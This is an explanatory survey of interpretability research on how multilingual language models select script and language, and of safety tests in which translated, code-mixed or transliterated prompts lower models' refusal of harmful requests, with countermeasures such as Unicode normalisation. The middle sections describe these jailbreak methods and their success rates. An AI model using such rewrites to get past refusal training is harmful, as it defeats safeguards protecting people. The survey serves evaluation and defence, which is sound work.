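A model that has learned several languages selects one language and one script each time it writes. Its answers don't show where in the computation this selection happens, so researchers examine the numbers the model computes between input and output, and change some of them to see the effect.

### Reading and changing activations

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3 8B. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, its *hidden state*, which starts as the token's embedding. *Attention heads* add information from earlier tokens to this list, and *neurons* add to it when they detect particular patterns. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state into scores for the next token. Researchers can apply this final step to the hidden state at an earlier layer to get a rough idea of which token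 the model is likely to predict.

A hidden state mixes many kinds of information. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that represents that state as a short list of active *features*, chosen from many thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as rain or the end of a quotation. Researchers can then count how many features two texts share, but a shared feature may have no effect on the model's answer.

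Interventions test for such effects. In *steering*, researchers average the hidden states h for two kinds of text, such as Hindi in Latin letters and Hindi in Devanagari, and subtract one average from the other. They then add the difference to the hidden states while the model writes something new:

v = mean(h, Latin) − mean(h, Devanagari)

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. If the model starts writing Hindi in Latin letters, the direction v influences its choice of script.

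*Activation patching* copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, describes the usual procedure. Researchers run a clean prompt and save its hidden states, then run a corrupted prompt and replace one of its hidden states, at one layer and one token, with the saved one. If the right answer returns, the saved state carried information the answer depends on.

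### The same Serbian sentence in two scripts

Serbian's two scripts make it possible to test whether features depend on meaning or spelling. For *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) prepared 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, and wrote all of them in both scripts. Karne ran them through five of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and recorded which of 65,536 features were active at the last token of each sentence, in three or four layers per model.

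On the Jaccard index, the same sentence in two scripts had an average overlap of 0.58. Paraphrases in the same script had 0.54, and unrelated sentences in different scripts had 0.28. If every sentence activated 100 features, the pairs would share about 73, 70 and 44 of them. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model size | Same sentence, two scripts | Paraphrase, same script | Unrelated sentences, two scripts |
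|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 1 billion | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 4 billion | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 12 billion | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| 27 billion | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

Karne concludes that changing the script alters the features less than paraphrasing does. This holds for the three larger models, but in the smallest one paraphrasing alters them less. The smallest model's overlap of 0.50 between scripts also means little, because unrelated sentences reached 0.42. The gap between the overlap across scripts and the overlap for unrelated sentences grows from 0.08 in the smallest model to 0.44 in the largest, which is the best evidence that larger models connect the two spellings.

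The comparison with unrelated sentences is also more reliable than the raw overlap because the features come from the last token. If that token is a full stop, which is the same in both scripts, it raises the overlap of every pair, related or not.

Serbian is an unusually favourable case because both scripts are common in everyday writing and their letters correspond almost one to one, so a model has many chances to learn the link. The study also contains no intervention, so it doesn't show that the model uses the shared features to understand either script.

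### Neurons that respond to one script

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the Serbian result. The researchers looked only at neurons and features that are active mainly for one language, and checked whether the same ones respond when a program rewrites the text in Latin letters. The overlap between a language's usual script and its Latin version was typically below 0.3, and the neurons and features active for the Latin version had almost no overlap with those for English. Shuffling the words of a sentence made much less difference, and the overlap often stayed above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean.

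The two studies count different features. A feature for rain that is active in every language adds to the overlap in the Serbian study, but Verma and colleagues would leave it out because it doesn't favour one language. The features they kept are the most likely to depend on the script. Their Latin text was also less natural than Latin-script Serbian. It came from fixed conversion rules, but people who type Hindi in Latin letters spell more freely.

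Despite the low overlap, the larger models, with eight and nine billion parameters, understood much of the romanised text well enough to translate it. Verma and colleagues suggest that separate internal routes for each script may help explain why changing the script can change whether a model refuses a request, but they did not test refusals.

In Llama 3.2 1B, researchers took neurons that respond to Hindi only when it is written in Devanagari and set them to their average values for English text. The model switched to fluent English, and its perplexity fell to 0.31 times the normal value. In Llama 3 8B, interfering with the corresponding neurons multiplied perplexity by 7.74. Both results show that these neurons affect the model's output, but perplexity moved in opposite directions, so the larger model may not have reacted in the same way.

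### Changing the script from inside

Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, looked for the part of a model that determines which script it writes in. They studied two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Aya Expanse, a multilingual model from Cohere, mainly using Hindi and Arabic prompts in native script and in Latin letters.

Latin spellings appeared in the models' intermediate predictions even when neither the input nor the output was in Latin letters. When Llama 2 13B, an older model, converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, its intermediate predictions included "ka", "adu" and "va", pieces of the romanised word *kaduva*. The other models showed the same tendency in their last ten layers, which suggests that they use Latin spelling as an intermediate step when converting between scripts. But finding these spellings in the intermediate predictions doesn't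 prove that the models need them.

The researchers then built steering vectors from 900 pairs of sentences. Moderate steering changed the script of most answers in both directions, but it was more reliable from Latin to the native script than the reverse. They also averaged the Hindi and Arabic vectors and applied the result to other languages. Steering towards Latin worked on most of the other scripts, including Cyrillic, Greek and Thai. Steering away from Latin did not consistently lead to one script. It sometimes moved Polish towards Cyrillic, Indonesian towards Thai and French towards Arabic.

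For a more precise test, Gurgurov and colleagues patched individual attention heads. They ran a prompt in both scripts and copied the output of selected heads from one run into the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, five heads in the later layers were enough to change the script of Hindi answers:

| When the researchers replaced the heads' output | Latin to Devanagari | Devanagari to Latin |
|---|---|---|
| At the first new token only | 36% | 4% |
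| At every new token | 100% | 77% |

Replacing the top three heads, or five random ones, had no effect. Heads identified using Hindi or Arabic also changed the script of most other languages tested, including Russian, Greek and Japanese, so they seem to affect script in general. Switching off the top ten heads turned 20% of native-script answers into Latin script but no Latin answers into native script, as expected if Latin is the default.

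Gurgurov and colleagues infer from these differences that Latin text occupies a broad region of the possible hidden states, while other scripts occupy narrow ones. That would explain why many different signals lead to Latin but only a specific one leads to Devanagari, but they did not measure the size of any region. A simpler explanation for the scattered results of the push away from Latin may be that a vector averaged from Hindi and Arabic points towards two scripts at once.

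Forcing a model to change script can also change the language it writes in. One prompt asked for a short story in Marathi, which, like Hindi, is written in Devanagari. Llama 3.1 8B normally began the story in Marathi, but after patching, it wrote one in Hindi using Latin letters. The study checked only the script, so this output counts as a success.

The same prompt in Latin letters produced a wrong reply without any patching. It contained *gosht*, a romanised form of the Marathi word for "story", and the model replied in Hindi about something that takes five or six ingredients. *Gosht* is also a common Latin spelling of the Hindi word for "meat", which probably explains the reply. The two words are spelled differently in Devanagari, so the ambiguity comes from the romanisation.

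### Steering a speech recogniser

Steering also works in Whisper, OpenAI's family of speech recognition models. Serbian can be written in Latin or Cyrillic script, and Whisper usually transcribes it in Latin. In *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration*, Shim, Choi and colleagues (2026) steered Whisper towards Cyrillic with a vector built from ten recordings. They scored the output against the correct Cyrillic text, with 1 meaning that every character matches.

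| Whisper model | No help | Cyrillic prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Medium | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Large v2 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

A vector built from a single recording worked nearly as well. A Serbian vector towards Latin letters also worked for other languages, with scores of 0.69 for Hindi and 0.67 for Russian but only 0.28 for Japanese and 0.20 for Korean. A vector towards Cyrillic made Whisper write Italian in Cyrillic letters, with a score of 0.43, although this combination is unlikely to have been common in its training data.

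Some of these scores are too low because the reference text comes from fixed conversion rules. A common Japanese particle is pronounced *wa* but written with a character that the rules convert to *ha*. Whisper wrote *wa*, which is closer to the speech but counts as an error. Since Whisper receives audio, it may also connect scripts more easily than a model that receives only text.

### Where Llama 3 8B switches to English

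Turkish and English both use Latin letters, so script steering can't explain why a model answers a Turkish question in English. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) studied such errors in Llama 3 8B on the monolingual prompts of the Language Confusion Benchmark.

Researchers used fastText to find each confusion point, here the first token in an unwanted language. They replaced that token with the one chosen by another version of Llama 3 8B, further trained on conversations in many languages. This raised the line-level pass rate from 36.5% to 68.9%, closing more than half the gap to the multilingual version's 96.8%. Some decoding methods also intervene at these points.

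Most of the switches probably came at or near the start of the answer. Before the change, 36.5% of answers passed, and 39.9% of all lines were in the right language. If the answers had similar numbers of lines, only about 5% of the lines in failed answers were in the right language. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence of how strongly the opening of an answer determines its language, and weaker evidence about single foreign words in the middle of a sentence.

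Nie and colleagues next looked at the ten most likely tokens at each layer, for prompts in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese. In the early and middle layers, most of these tokens were English for both successful and failed answers. In the last few layers, tokens in the intended language overtook the English ones in successful answers but not in failed ones.

The two groups of answers looked alike until the late layers, which is the informative result. They had to differ at the last layer because the researchers sorted them by what the model wrote. The language labels are rough because fastText had to label single tokens.

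To find the neurons responsible, the researchers measured how much each one raised the probability of the token w at the confusion point:

importance = log p(w | with the neuron) − log p(w | without it)

The most important neurons were concentrated in the final layers. Some are also useful, so switching off the ones that appeared most often did not change average accuracy. The best method compared Llama 3 8B with its multilingual version and chose the 100 neurons per language (out of about 459,000) whose importance had fallen most. The table shows the share of lines in the right language.

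| Language | Original | Confusion points replaced | 100 neurons switched off | Multilingual version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 74% | 95% | 97% | 100% |
| Italian | 40% | 88% | 95% | 100% |
| Russian | 28% | 83% | 89% | 100% |
| Turkish | 38% | 56% | 57% | 97% |
| Japanese | 17% | 55% | 50% | 96% |
| Korean | 24% | 49% | 40% | 100% |
| Average of 14 languages | 36% | 71% | 78% | 98% |

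The edited model was more than ten percentage points behind the multilingual version in 10 of the 14 languages, although Nie and colleagues describe the two as equal for most languages. The improvement carried over to prompts from other collections, so the neurons were not specific to the questions used to find them.

The side effects were small on average but varied between languages. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, average accuracy fell from 46.4% to 44.9%. Accuracy rose from 46% to 52% in Turkish but fell from 46% to 37% in Vietnamese and from 37% to 30% in Russian, below the 33% expected from guessing. Accuracy in judging whether reviews were positive hardly changed.

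The method has limited practical value because it needs a multilingual version of the model to find the neurons, and that version already does better. Llama 3.1 8B, the official successor, also wrote 98.8% of its lines in the right language without any editing. The experiment is more useful as evidence about causes, because it shows that a model that knows Korean can still answer in English if a small part of its last layers makes English tokens more likely.

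Together with the Serbian results, this makes it plausible that a model can represent meaning in a shared way across scripts and languages and still write in the wrong one. No study has yet shown both the shared representation and the wrong output in the same model with the same text. The errors in Llama 3 8B were mostly switches to English, so they don't show how a model separates closely related languages such as Indonesian and Malay, where the neurons involved could be different or hard to isolate.

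### One foreign letter inside a word

The script experiments respell whole texts, which gives the model plenty of evidence about what has changed. With a homoglyph, the model gets only one odd letter and a few fragments, such as d, о and ctor for "dоctor". None of these experiments traces how the model processes such a word, but two studies examine a similar case, damaged words in a single script.

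Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, split ordinary questions into single characters, so that each letter became a separate token. They then checked whether the original whole-word tokens could be read from the hidden states. These are the results for a set of easy science questions, with word recovery measured at each model's best layer:

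| Model | Accuracy, normal tokens | Change with single characters | Words recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 69.9% |

All three models rebuilt many of the words. Accuracy dropped sharply when Yang and colleagues removed the rebuilt words from the hidden states starting at an early layer, but removing them only in later layers had little effect. Blocking attention between the letters of the same word in the first five layers also made the models worse at rebuilding words. The models therefore seem to assemble words early and then work with them much as usual.

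The total share of words a model recovers is a poor predictor of its accuracy, since Qwen recovered fewer words than Llama but lost far less accuracy. When the model recovers them may matter more, because Llama recovered only about a quarter of the words by the end of its early layers and most of the rest too late to use them.

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) searched Gemma 2 for the parts that deal with misspelt words. In one comparison, the model scored 0.46 on misspelt text with the identified neurons switched off, and 0.61 with random neurons switched off. But switching off the identified neurons also lowered the score on correct text, from 0.91 to 0.73, so these neurons do more than repair typos. The search can't distinguish attention heads that correct an error from heads that the error disrupts. One of the heads it found normally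 recognises sentence boundaries.

To read "dоctor", a model has to assemble the fragments and also treat the Cyrillic о as a Latin o. Splitting a word into its own letters tests only the assembly, but activation patching could test both steps. Researchers would put "doctor" and "dоctor" into the same question, copy hidden states from the clean run into the altered one layer by layer, and find the layer after which the copy no longer improves the answer. If that layer is early, the model has already recovered the word by itself. The same test on the disguised digit in the jug problem could show whether Gemini's error began with the character or with its memory of the textbook version, though it would need a model whose hidden states researchers can access.

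## Safety tests with mixed languages and scripts

A model that can read an altered sentence may still respond to it differently from the ordinary version. This matters most for harmful requests, which developers train chatbots to refuse. Researchers take requests that a model refuses in English, rewrite them in another language or script, and count how many it still refuses. Here are the usual kinds of rewriting, applied to a harmless question with Serbian as the other language:

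| Change | "Where is the book?" becomes |
|---|---|
| Translation | Gde je knjiga? |
| Code-switching | Where is the knjiga? |
| Transliteration | Где је књига? |

Some linguists use "code-switching" only for changes of language between sentences and call a change within a sentence "code-mixing". But many researchers use the terms interchangeably, as Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026) note in *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*.

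The usual score is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. Studies differ in what they count as complying, so their rates are often not comparable.

### Paired prompts in 18 languages

The broadest of these tests is the benchmark in *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026). The researchers took 385 harmful English requests from an existing collection and had GPT-5.4 write a harmless twin for each, with the same structure and a similar length. Human reviewers checked the twins. The researchers then produced four versions of every prompt in each of 18 languages, 55,440 prompts in all. The first two versions are a plain translation and a transliteration. The third, code-switching, translates only the words that differ between the twins. The fourth, "translationese", was translated into the other language, back into English and into the other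 language again, which gives it the style of machine translation.

Ifebi and colleagues grouped the languages into four tiers by amount of training data, from Tier 1 (most) to Tier 4 (least). They tested three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They machine-translated the answers into English and used a classifier called WildGuard to label refusals. They counted every other answer as a successful attack.

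With plain translation, Llama 3.1 8B had an average success rate of about 8% in Tier 1 and nearly 80% in Tier 4. In Tier 4, Qwen2.5 7B reached about 55% and Aya Expanse 8B about 35%. The rates for code-switching depended less on the tier. The sharpest change came between Tiers 2 and 3, as these refusal figures show:

| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 75% | 31% |
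| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 88% | 50% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 75% | 75% | 31% |

These figures are probably shares of the language-and-version combinations that a model mostly refused, not shares of answers. Each one matches a whole number of combinations, such as 16 of the 20 in Tier 1 or 5 of the 16 in Tier 3. For Aya in Tier 4, the study reports 95% compliance, which is hard to reconcile with a success rate of about 35% for plain translation.

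The transliteration results need checking before anyone relies on them. The success rate was very high for some languages and zero for others, which Ifebi and colleagues attribute to the script. But some of the languages with a rate of zero already use Latin letters. Transliterating these should change little apart from accent marks, yet Qwen's rate for one of them was 75% with plain translation and 0% with transliteration. The reported gaps from Qwen's English rate are also inconsistent. This language is listed as 38 percentage points below English, which implies an English rate of 38%, but another is listed as 48 points below, which requires an English rate of at least 48%.

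### Why relevance has to count

A model that misunderstands a request may answer a different question. Ifebi and colleagues excluded answers that were very short, contained invalid characters or were in an unexpected language, but a fluent answer on the wrong subject still counted as a success. An example with invented numbers, for 100 harmful requests in each language, shows how much this can matter:

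| | English | A language with little training data |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 90 | 20 |
| Answers on another subject | 0 | 50 |
| Answers that give the harmful help | 10 | 30 |
| Success rate if every non-refusal counts | 10% | 80% |
| Success rate if only harmful help counts | 10% | 30% |

The model is less safe in the second language by both counts, but the gap is 70 points by one and 20 points by the other.

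A safety test can count an attack as successful even when the model's answer doesn't address the request. *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* (Aswal and Jaiswal, 2025) reports relevance separately, as the share of non-refusing answers that addressed the request. In one setting, attacks on an older Gemma model had a success rate of 98% but a relevance rate of only 27%, so most of the successes can't have been answers to the question. In another setting, attacks on GPT-4o mini had a success rate of only 50%, but this result is more worrying because 99% of the model's answers were relevant.

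Even an answer on the right subject may contain nothing dangerous. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) scored refusals and unsafe content separately in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*. In one of their language mixes, the model refused 84.7% of the requests and gave unsafe help with 11.6%. Counting every non-refusal as a successful attack would have put the attack success rate at 15.3%.

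Tests of refusal also need harmless prompts as a control, because a model may refuse a prompt that it can't read. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) included harmless prompts in all 23 of its languages. In one language with little training data, Qwen2.5 7B refused 43.5% of the harmful prompts and 39.8% of the harmless ones, so most of its refusals probably had nothing to do with harm. The matched harmless prompts in *Minionese* could serve as the same control, but its success rates cover only the harmful prompts.

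Most of these scores also depend on another language model to judge the answers. Zhou and colleagues had two people check 185 answers. Their two automatic judges matched the final human labels on whether an answer was a refusal in 182 and 183 cases, and on whether it was unsafe in 178 and 177. Judges may do worse in languages with less training data. *AfriGuard* (2026), which covers ten African languages, found higher refusal rates with its own evaluator than with a standard one, possibly because the standard one cut off long answers.

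### Mixed prompts in ten languages

The largest increases from code-mixing come from Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*. They mixed English with each of ten languages. The other language supplied the grammar and about 60% of the text, an attempt to imitate how bilingual people write. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was harmful, which is a stricter test than the absence of a refusal. These are the averages for general requests, which don't refer to any particular culture:

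| Model | English prompts | Mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| "phi-4B", from Microsoft's Phi family | 9.19% | 67.58% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.24% | 72.07% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.84% | 49.08% |

The study's text gives slightly different figures for the Phi model, 9.46% and 69.08%. For requests about subjects that are sensitive in a particular culture, the English rates were already higher, at 37% to 75%, and the mixed rates were 69% to 85%.

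Banerjee and colleagues say that closeness to English did not protect the models, since rates also rose for German and Spanish, which share many words with it. They also say that more distant languages had some of the largest changes, but in their figures the increases do not consistently follow distance from English. Phi's largest increase was for a language close to English, while Llama's two smallest were for languages that share much of English's vocabulary.

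The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. Every English percentage for the general requests corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 74, but most of the mixed percentages do not. The two columns may be based on different numbers of answers, or the mixed percentages may be averages of several runs. The figures also come without a human check of GPT-4o's labels.

### Misreading, missed warnings and weak refusals

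A model may answer a harmful request because it misreads the request. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a joint test by government AI institutes, found more invented or meaningless answers in languages with less training data. Zhou and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify the two main parts of each mixed request, and it identified both in only 70.4% of the prompts. Misreading can explain irrelevant answers and why a model overlooks a harmful word in a request it otherwise follows, but it can't easily explain a detailed, relevant answer to the harmful part.

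A separate filter that screens requests before they reach the model may also miss the request. In *BanglaShield* (2026), six language models used as classifiers labelled 47.0% of unsafe prompts in Bangla script as safe, and 63.4% when the Bangla was in Latin letters. But filters can't explain the *Minionese* results, because Ifebi and colleagues sent the prompts straight to the models. Filters matter for commercial chatbots, where an outsider often can't tell whether the model or a filter refused.

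The remaining possibility is that the model understands the request, but its training to refuse doesn't carry over to the new form. Aziz and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in languages with a lot of training data and 43.9% in languages with little. In the languages with little training data, they refused only 9.8% of harmless prompts.

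The researchers built a direction v from harmless to harmful prompts in the same way as the steering vectors for script, using ten languages with much training data. It gave them a harmfulness score for each new prompt:

s = h · v

where h is the prompt's hidden state in a middle layer. Suppose harmful English prompts score about 10, harmless ones score about 2, and the model refuses anything above 7. If the same harmful prompts score 6 in another language, they are still easy to tell from the harmless ones, but the model answers them. Aziz and colleagues found this pattern. Harmful prompts scored lower in languages with little training data, but the score still separated them from harmless ones in most cases.

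Removing the direction from the hidden states almost eliminated refusals in Qwen and reduced them to below 15% in the other two models, so the direction affects refusal. Adding it restored many refusals in the weaker languages, but this result is less informative because adding the direction strongly enough can make a model refuse whether or not it has detected harm.

Ifebi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for Tier 3 but not for Tier 4. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take hidden states as input, to separate the harmful prompts from their harmless twins. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt ranks above a random harmless one. The AUC was at least 0.85 in Tiers 1 to 3, although the models answered many of the harmful prompts in Tier 3. It fell almost to 0.5, the level of guessing, in the late layers for some Tier 4 languages.

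Aziz and colleagues found no such collapse, even though they tested two of the same models and some of the same languages. The harmless prompts may explain the difference. In *Minionese*, each harmless prompt has nearly the same wording as a harmful one, so a probe has to detect the harm itself. Aziz and colleagues used separate sets of harmful and harmless prompts, which can also differ in subject or style, so a probe could separate them without detecting harm. The paired prompts in *Minionese* are therefore the stricter test.

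Ifebi and colleagues also report that the directions for harm in English and in Tier 4 languages are nearly at right angles, and infer that the harm signal never reaches the part of the model that refuses. However, any two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so poorly fitted probes would give the same result. Their main measurements used plain translation, so their explanations for code-switching and transliteration are untested. They did no activation patching and acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

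Banerjee and colleagues measured how much each word influenced the answer. In one example, the word for the central harm scored 0.92 in the English prompt and 0.33 in the mixed one. They conclude that the model no longer recognises the harmful intent. But translating only the most harmful words in an English prompt did not reproduce the effect of a fully mixed prompt, so the lower influence of those words can't be the whole cause.

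A gap between understanding and action also appears with harmless requests. *Script Gap* (2025) tested how well models judge the urgency of health messages in Indian languages. When messages were typed in Latin letters, the models usually captured the symptoms in their written reasoning but performed 8.6% worse on average than when messages were in the native script.

The evidence therefore best supports weak refusal as the explanation when the model knows the language reasonably well. Misreading is probably a large part of the explanation when the model barely knows the language, and counting irrelevant answers as successful attacks then exaggerates the danger.

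### Tokeniser or safety training?

Aswal and Jaiswal attribute the gap to the tokeniser, which splits informal phonetic spellings into harmless-looking pieces, so the model understands the request but the pieces do not trigger its safety training. Too little safety training in other languages and spellings would produce the same behaviour, because unusual spellings are rare in the training examples as well as being split into more pieces.

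To separate the effect of tokenisation from that of missing safety examples, researchers would have to change one and hold the other fixed. They could leave harmful English requests unchanged but split the words into smaller tokens, as Yang and colleagues did with ordinary science questions. If refusals fell as much as they do with altered spellings, splitting alone would be enough to cause the drop. They could also give identical safety training to models that differ only in their tokenisers, such as the 14 in *TokSuite*. Finally, they could keep the tokeniser and add safety examples in the missing languages and spellings. If the gap in refusals closed, the tokeniser itself would not be an obstacle.

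Aswal and Jaiswal's own results suggest that training is partly responsible. They restored refusals without changing the tokeniser, by making a model's later layers respond to altered prompts as they do to English ones. The increases that Banerjee and colleagues found for German and Spanish also suggest that odd spellings aren't necessary, since these languages have ordinary spellings and plenty of training text.

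Zhou and colleagues point out that "training" can refer to two stages. A model may have seen too little of a language in pre-training to recognise harm in it, or it may recognise the harm but have had too few safety examples in that language. Telling these explanations apart requires a record of how much of each language went into each stage, and controlled comparisons between models.

### Larger and newer models

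Vij and colleagues tested two larger open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages, and human annotators made the final judgement. An answer was acceptable only if it was safe and relevant. Results in the other languages stayed within about 10 to 15% of those in English, a much smaller gap than in *Minionese*, even though irrelevant answers counted against the models here. The prompts were translations rather than deliberate mixtures.

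Their annotators also found answers in Malay and Cantonese that contained material from closely related languages, a kind of confusion the Language Confusion Benchmark can't measure. In several languages, answers opened with a warning but then gave part of the harmful instructions, which a yes-or-no label for refusal doesn't describe well.

In the most recent test of mixed prompts, Zhou and colleagues divided each of 190 harmful requests into two parts and wrote each part in English, Chinese or Spanish, which gives nine combinations. GPT-5.4-mini refused 97.4% to 99.5% of the requests, depending on the combination, while Mistral Small 4 refused 73.7% to 88.4%. Swapping the languages of the two parts changed Mistral's refusal rate by up to 13.7 points, but GPT-5.4-mini's by less than 2. Mixing languages therefore doesn't work against every newer model. But all three languages have abundant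 training data, and the study didn't test Tier 4 languages or transliteration.

Companies' own tests of their leading models have covered languages unevenly. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* reports single-question safety tests of Claude Opus 4.1 in English only. Tests of the later Claude Mythos Preview covered seven languages, according to *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on that model. The model gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests, with minimal differences between languages. Six of the seven languages are in the top two tiers in *Minionese* and the other is in Tier 3, so the figure doesn't cover the languages in which the small open models did worst.

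## Experiments with countermeasures

Developers can clean text before a model reads it and control which language the model writes in. Cleaning can also damage legitimate text. Most of the newer output controls detect a wrong language by its script, so they do little to prevent confusion between related languages that share an alphabet.

### Cleaning text with fixed rules

Three simple treatments rely on Unicode's tables: NFKC normalisation, a look-alike mapping that turns the text into its skeleton, and a script flag that leaves the text alone but marks every word that mixes scripts. Here is what they do to two disguised English words and two ordinary Russian ones:

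| Text | After NFKC | Skeleton | Script flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| bаnk, with a Cyrillic а | unchanged | bank | flagged |
| 𝐜𝐚𝐭, in bold mathematical letters | cat | cat | not flagged |
| сахар, "sugar" | unchanged | caxap | not flagged |
| USB-кабель, "USB cable" | unchanged | USB and a jumble of letters | flagged |

The flag misses the bold letters because Unicode treats mathematical letters like digits, which belong to every script. NFKC and the flag work well together because each handles a substitution that the other misses. Neither catches an English word written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes.

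Flagging "USB-кабель" ("USB cable") for mixing scripts is a false alarm, because Russian writers often join a Latin abbreviation or brand name to a Russian word with a hyphen. A program can avoid this mistake by checking the parts on either side of the hyphen separately. Checking whole sentences would cause many more false alarms, because sentences like "Я купил iPhone" ("I bought an iPhone") also mix scripts.

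Even a low rate of false alarms matters if disguised words are rare. Suppose one message in 10,000 contains a disguised word, and one honest message in 100 contains a word like "USB-кабель" that triggers the same flag. In a million messages, a flag that catches every disguised word would mark 100 messages correctly and about 10,000 honest ones by mistake, so 99% of its alarms would be false. Such a flag could prompt a closer check, but blocking every flagged message would mostly affect honest users.

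### Why skeletons suit comparison

If a developer rewrote text as its skeleton, replacing look-alike characters with a single standard form, *сор* would become "cop" and *сахар* would become "caxap", which would reach a model as unfamiliar Latin fragments. This would also corrupt English text by changing "11 tablets" to "ll tablets".

These distortions do no harm in a comparison, because the program applies them to both strings, checks whether the resulting skeletons match, and then discards the skeletons. The tests in the Unicode Consortium's conformance rules determine whether two strings are confusable, or whether a string has a look-alike in a given set of scripts, but not what the writer meant.

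Running text has no second string to compare a flagged word with, but a dictionary could supply one. A program could rewrite a flagged word such as "bаnk" only if a dictionary word has the same skeleton. It would correct "bаnk" and leave "USB-кабель" alone, but it would miss names, as well as words written entirely in look-alikes.

According to docs.rs' *disarm 0.11.0*, the documentation of a text-cleaning library, programmers' most common mistake is to use transliteration against homoglyphs. Transliteration replaces letters by sound, and Cyrillic р sounds like r, so it would turn "раypal" into "raypal". A look-alike mapping would give "paypal".

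A program that screens text for HTML tags also has to do so after normalising. NFKC can convert a harmless fullwidth "＜" into the ordinary "<" that begins a tag, and an earlier check would miss it.

### Repair by a language model

Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025), in *The Lies Characters Tell*, used language models to repair tweets in which homoglyphs masked offensive content. In their indirect method, a program replaces every non-Latin character with a marker, and the model fills in the blanks. The altered "dоctor" would reach the model as something like "d_ctor". In the direct method, the model sees the altered text and decides which characters to replace with Latin letters. Neither method needs a list of look-alikes, so both can handle characters missing from Unicode's list.

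With GPT-4o-mini, the repaired tweets had an average cosine similarity to the originals of 0.91 for the indirect method and 0.96 for the direct one. Cosine similarity compares texts represented as lists of numbers, and equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The direct method probably did better because the indirect method replaces look-alike characters with blanks. "B_t" could be "bat", "bet" or "but", while the look-alike character usually shows which vowel the writer intended. The indirect method also blanks out legitimate characters, such as those in a Russian name.

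The average of 0.96 measures similarity to the original text, not the share of repairs that were correct. If similarity is calculated from word counts, a tweet of 20 different words that loses only the word "not" during repair still scores 0.97, although its meaning has been reversed. The averages also don't show whether the model does better than a fixed mapping, which restores every look-alike on its list but can damage legitimate text. A fair comparison would count exact repairs and new errors for both methods.

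Models differ in how well they repair altered text. In *Close or Cloze?*, Moffett and Dhingra tested how well models restore words altered in nine ways, based on sound, typing errors or appearance. The largest commercial models did about as well as people, but open models were clearly worse at restoring words with visual changes. Models had trouble with words that are hard to guess from context, and the disguised digit in the jug problem is similarly hard to guess.

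### Examples and multilingual training

Marchisio and colleagues tried several ways to keep Cohere's Command R from producing text in unwanted languages. One was *few-shot prompting*, which puts a few example questions with good answers before the real question. They chose examples in languages other than the desired one so that the model would learn the task and not the language.

They also trained the base model further with *instruction tuning*, which teaches a model to imitate sample answers, and then *preference tuning*, which teaches it to favour the better of two answers. In the multilingual version, 10% of the instruction data and 50% of the preference data were in languages other than English.

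| Version of Command R | Monolingual LPR | Monolingual WPR | Cross-lingual LPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.2% | 98.7% | 1.1% |
| Base model, one example | 94.1% | 100.0% | 90.7% |
| Base model, five examples | 99.0% | 100.0% | 95.0% |
| English instruction tuning | 77.8% | 96.2% | 78.3% |
| followed by English preference tuning | 74.3% | 90.9% | 85.7% |
| Multilingual instruction tuning | 98.3% | 95.5% | 78.2% |
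| followed by multilingual preference tuning | 98.9% | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Released model | 98.6% | 96.3% | 68.1% |
| Released model, one example | 68.3% | 92.7% | 82.9% |

Five examples nearly solved the problem for the base model. But one example in another language lowered the released model's monolingual pass rate by 30 points, so using examples is risky for a model that already answers in the user's language.

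A small amount of multilingual data was enough to make the model answer Korean questions in Korean. For cross-lingual requests, multilingual data in the first stage of training worked no better than English data, probably because the model mainly has to follow an instruction written in English. Preference tuning increased the number of answers with stray words, even when half of its data was multilingual.

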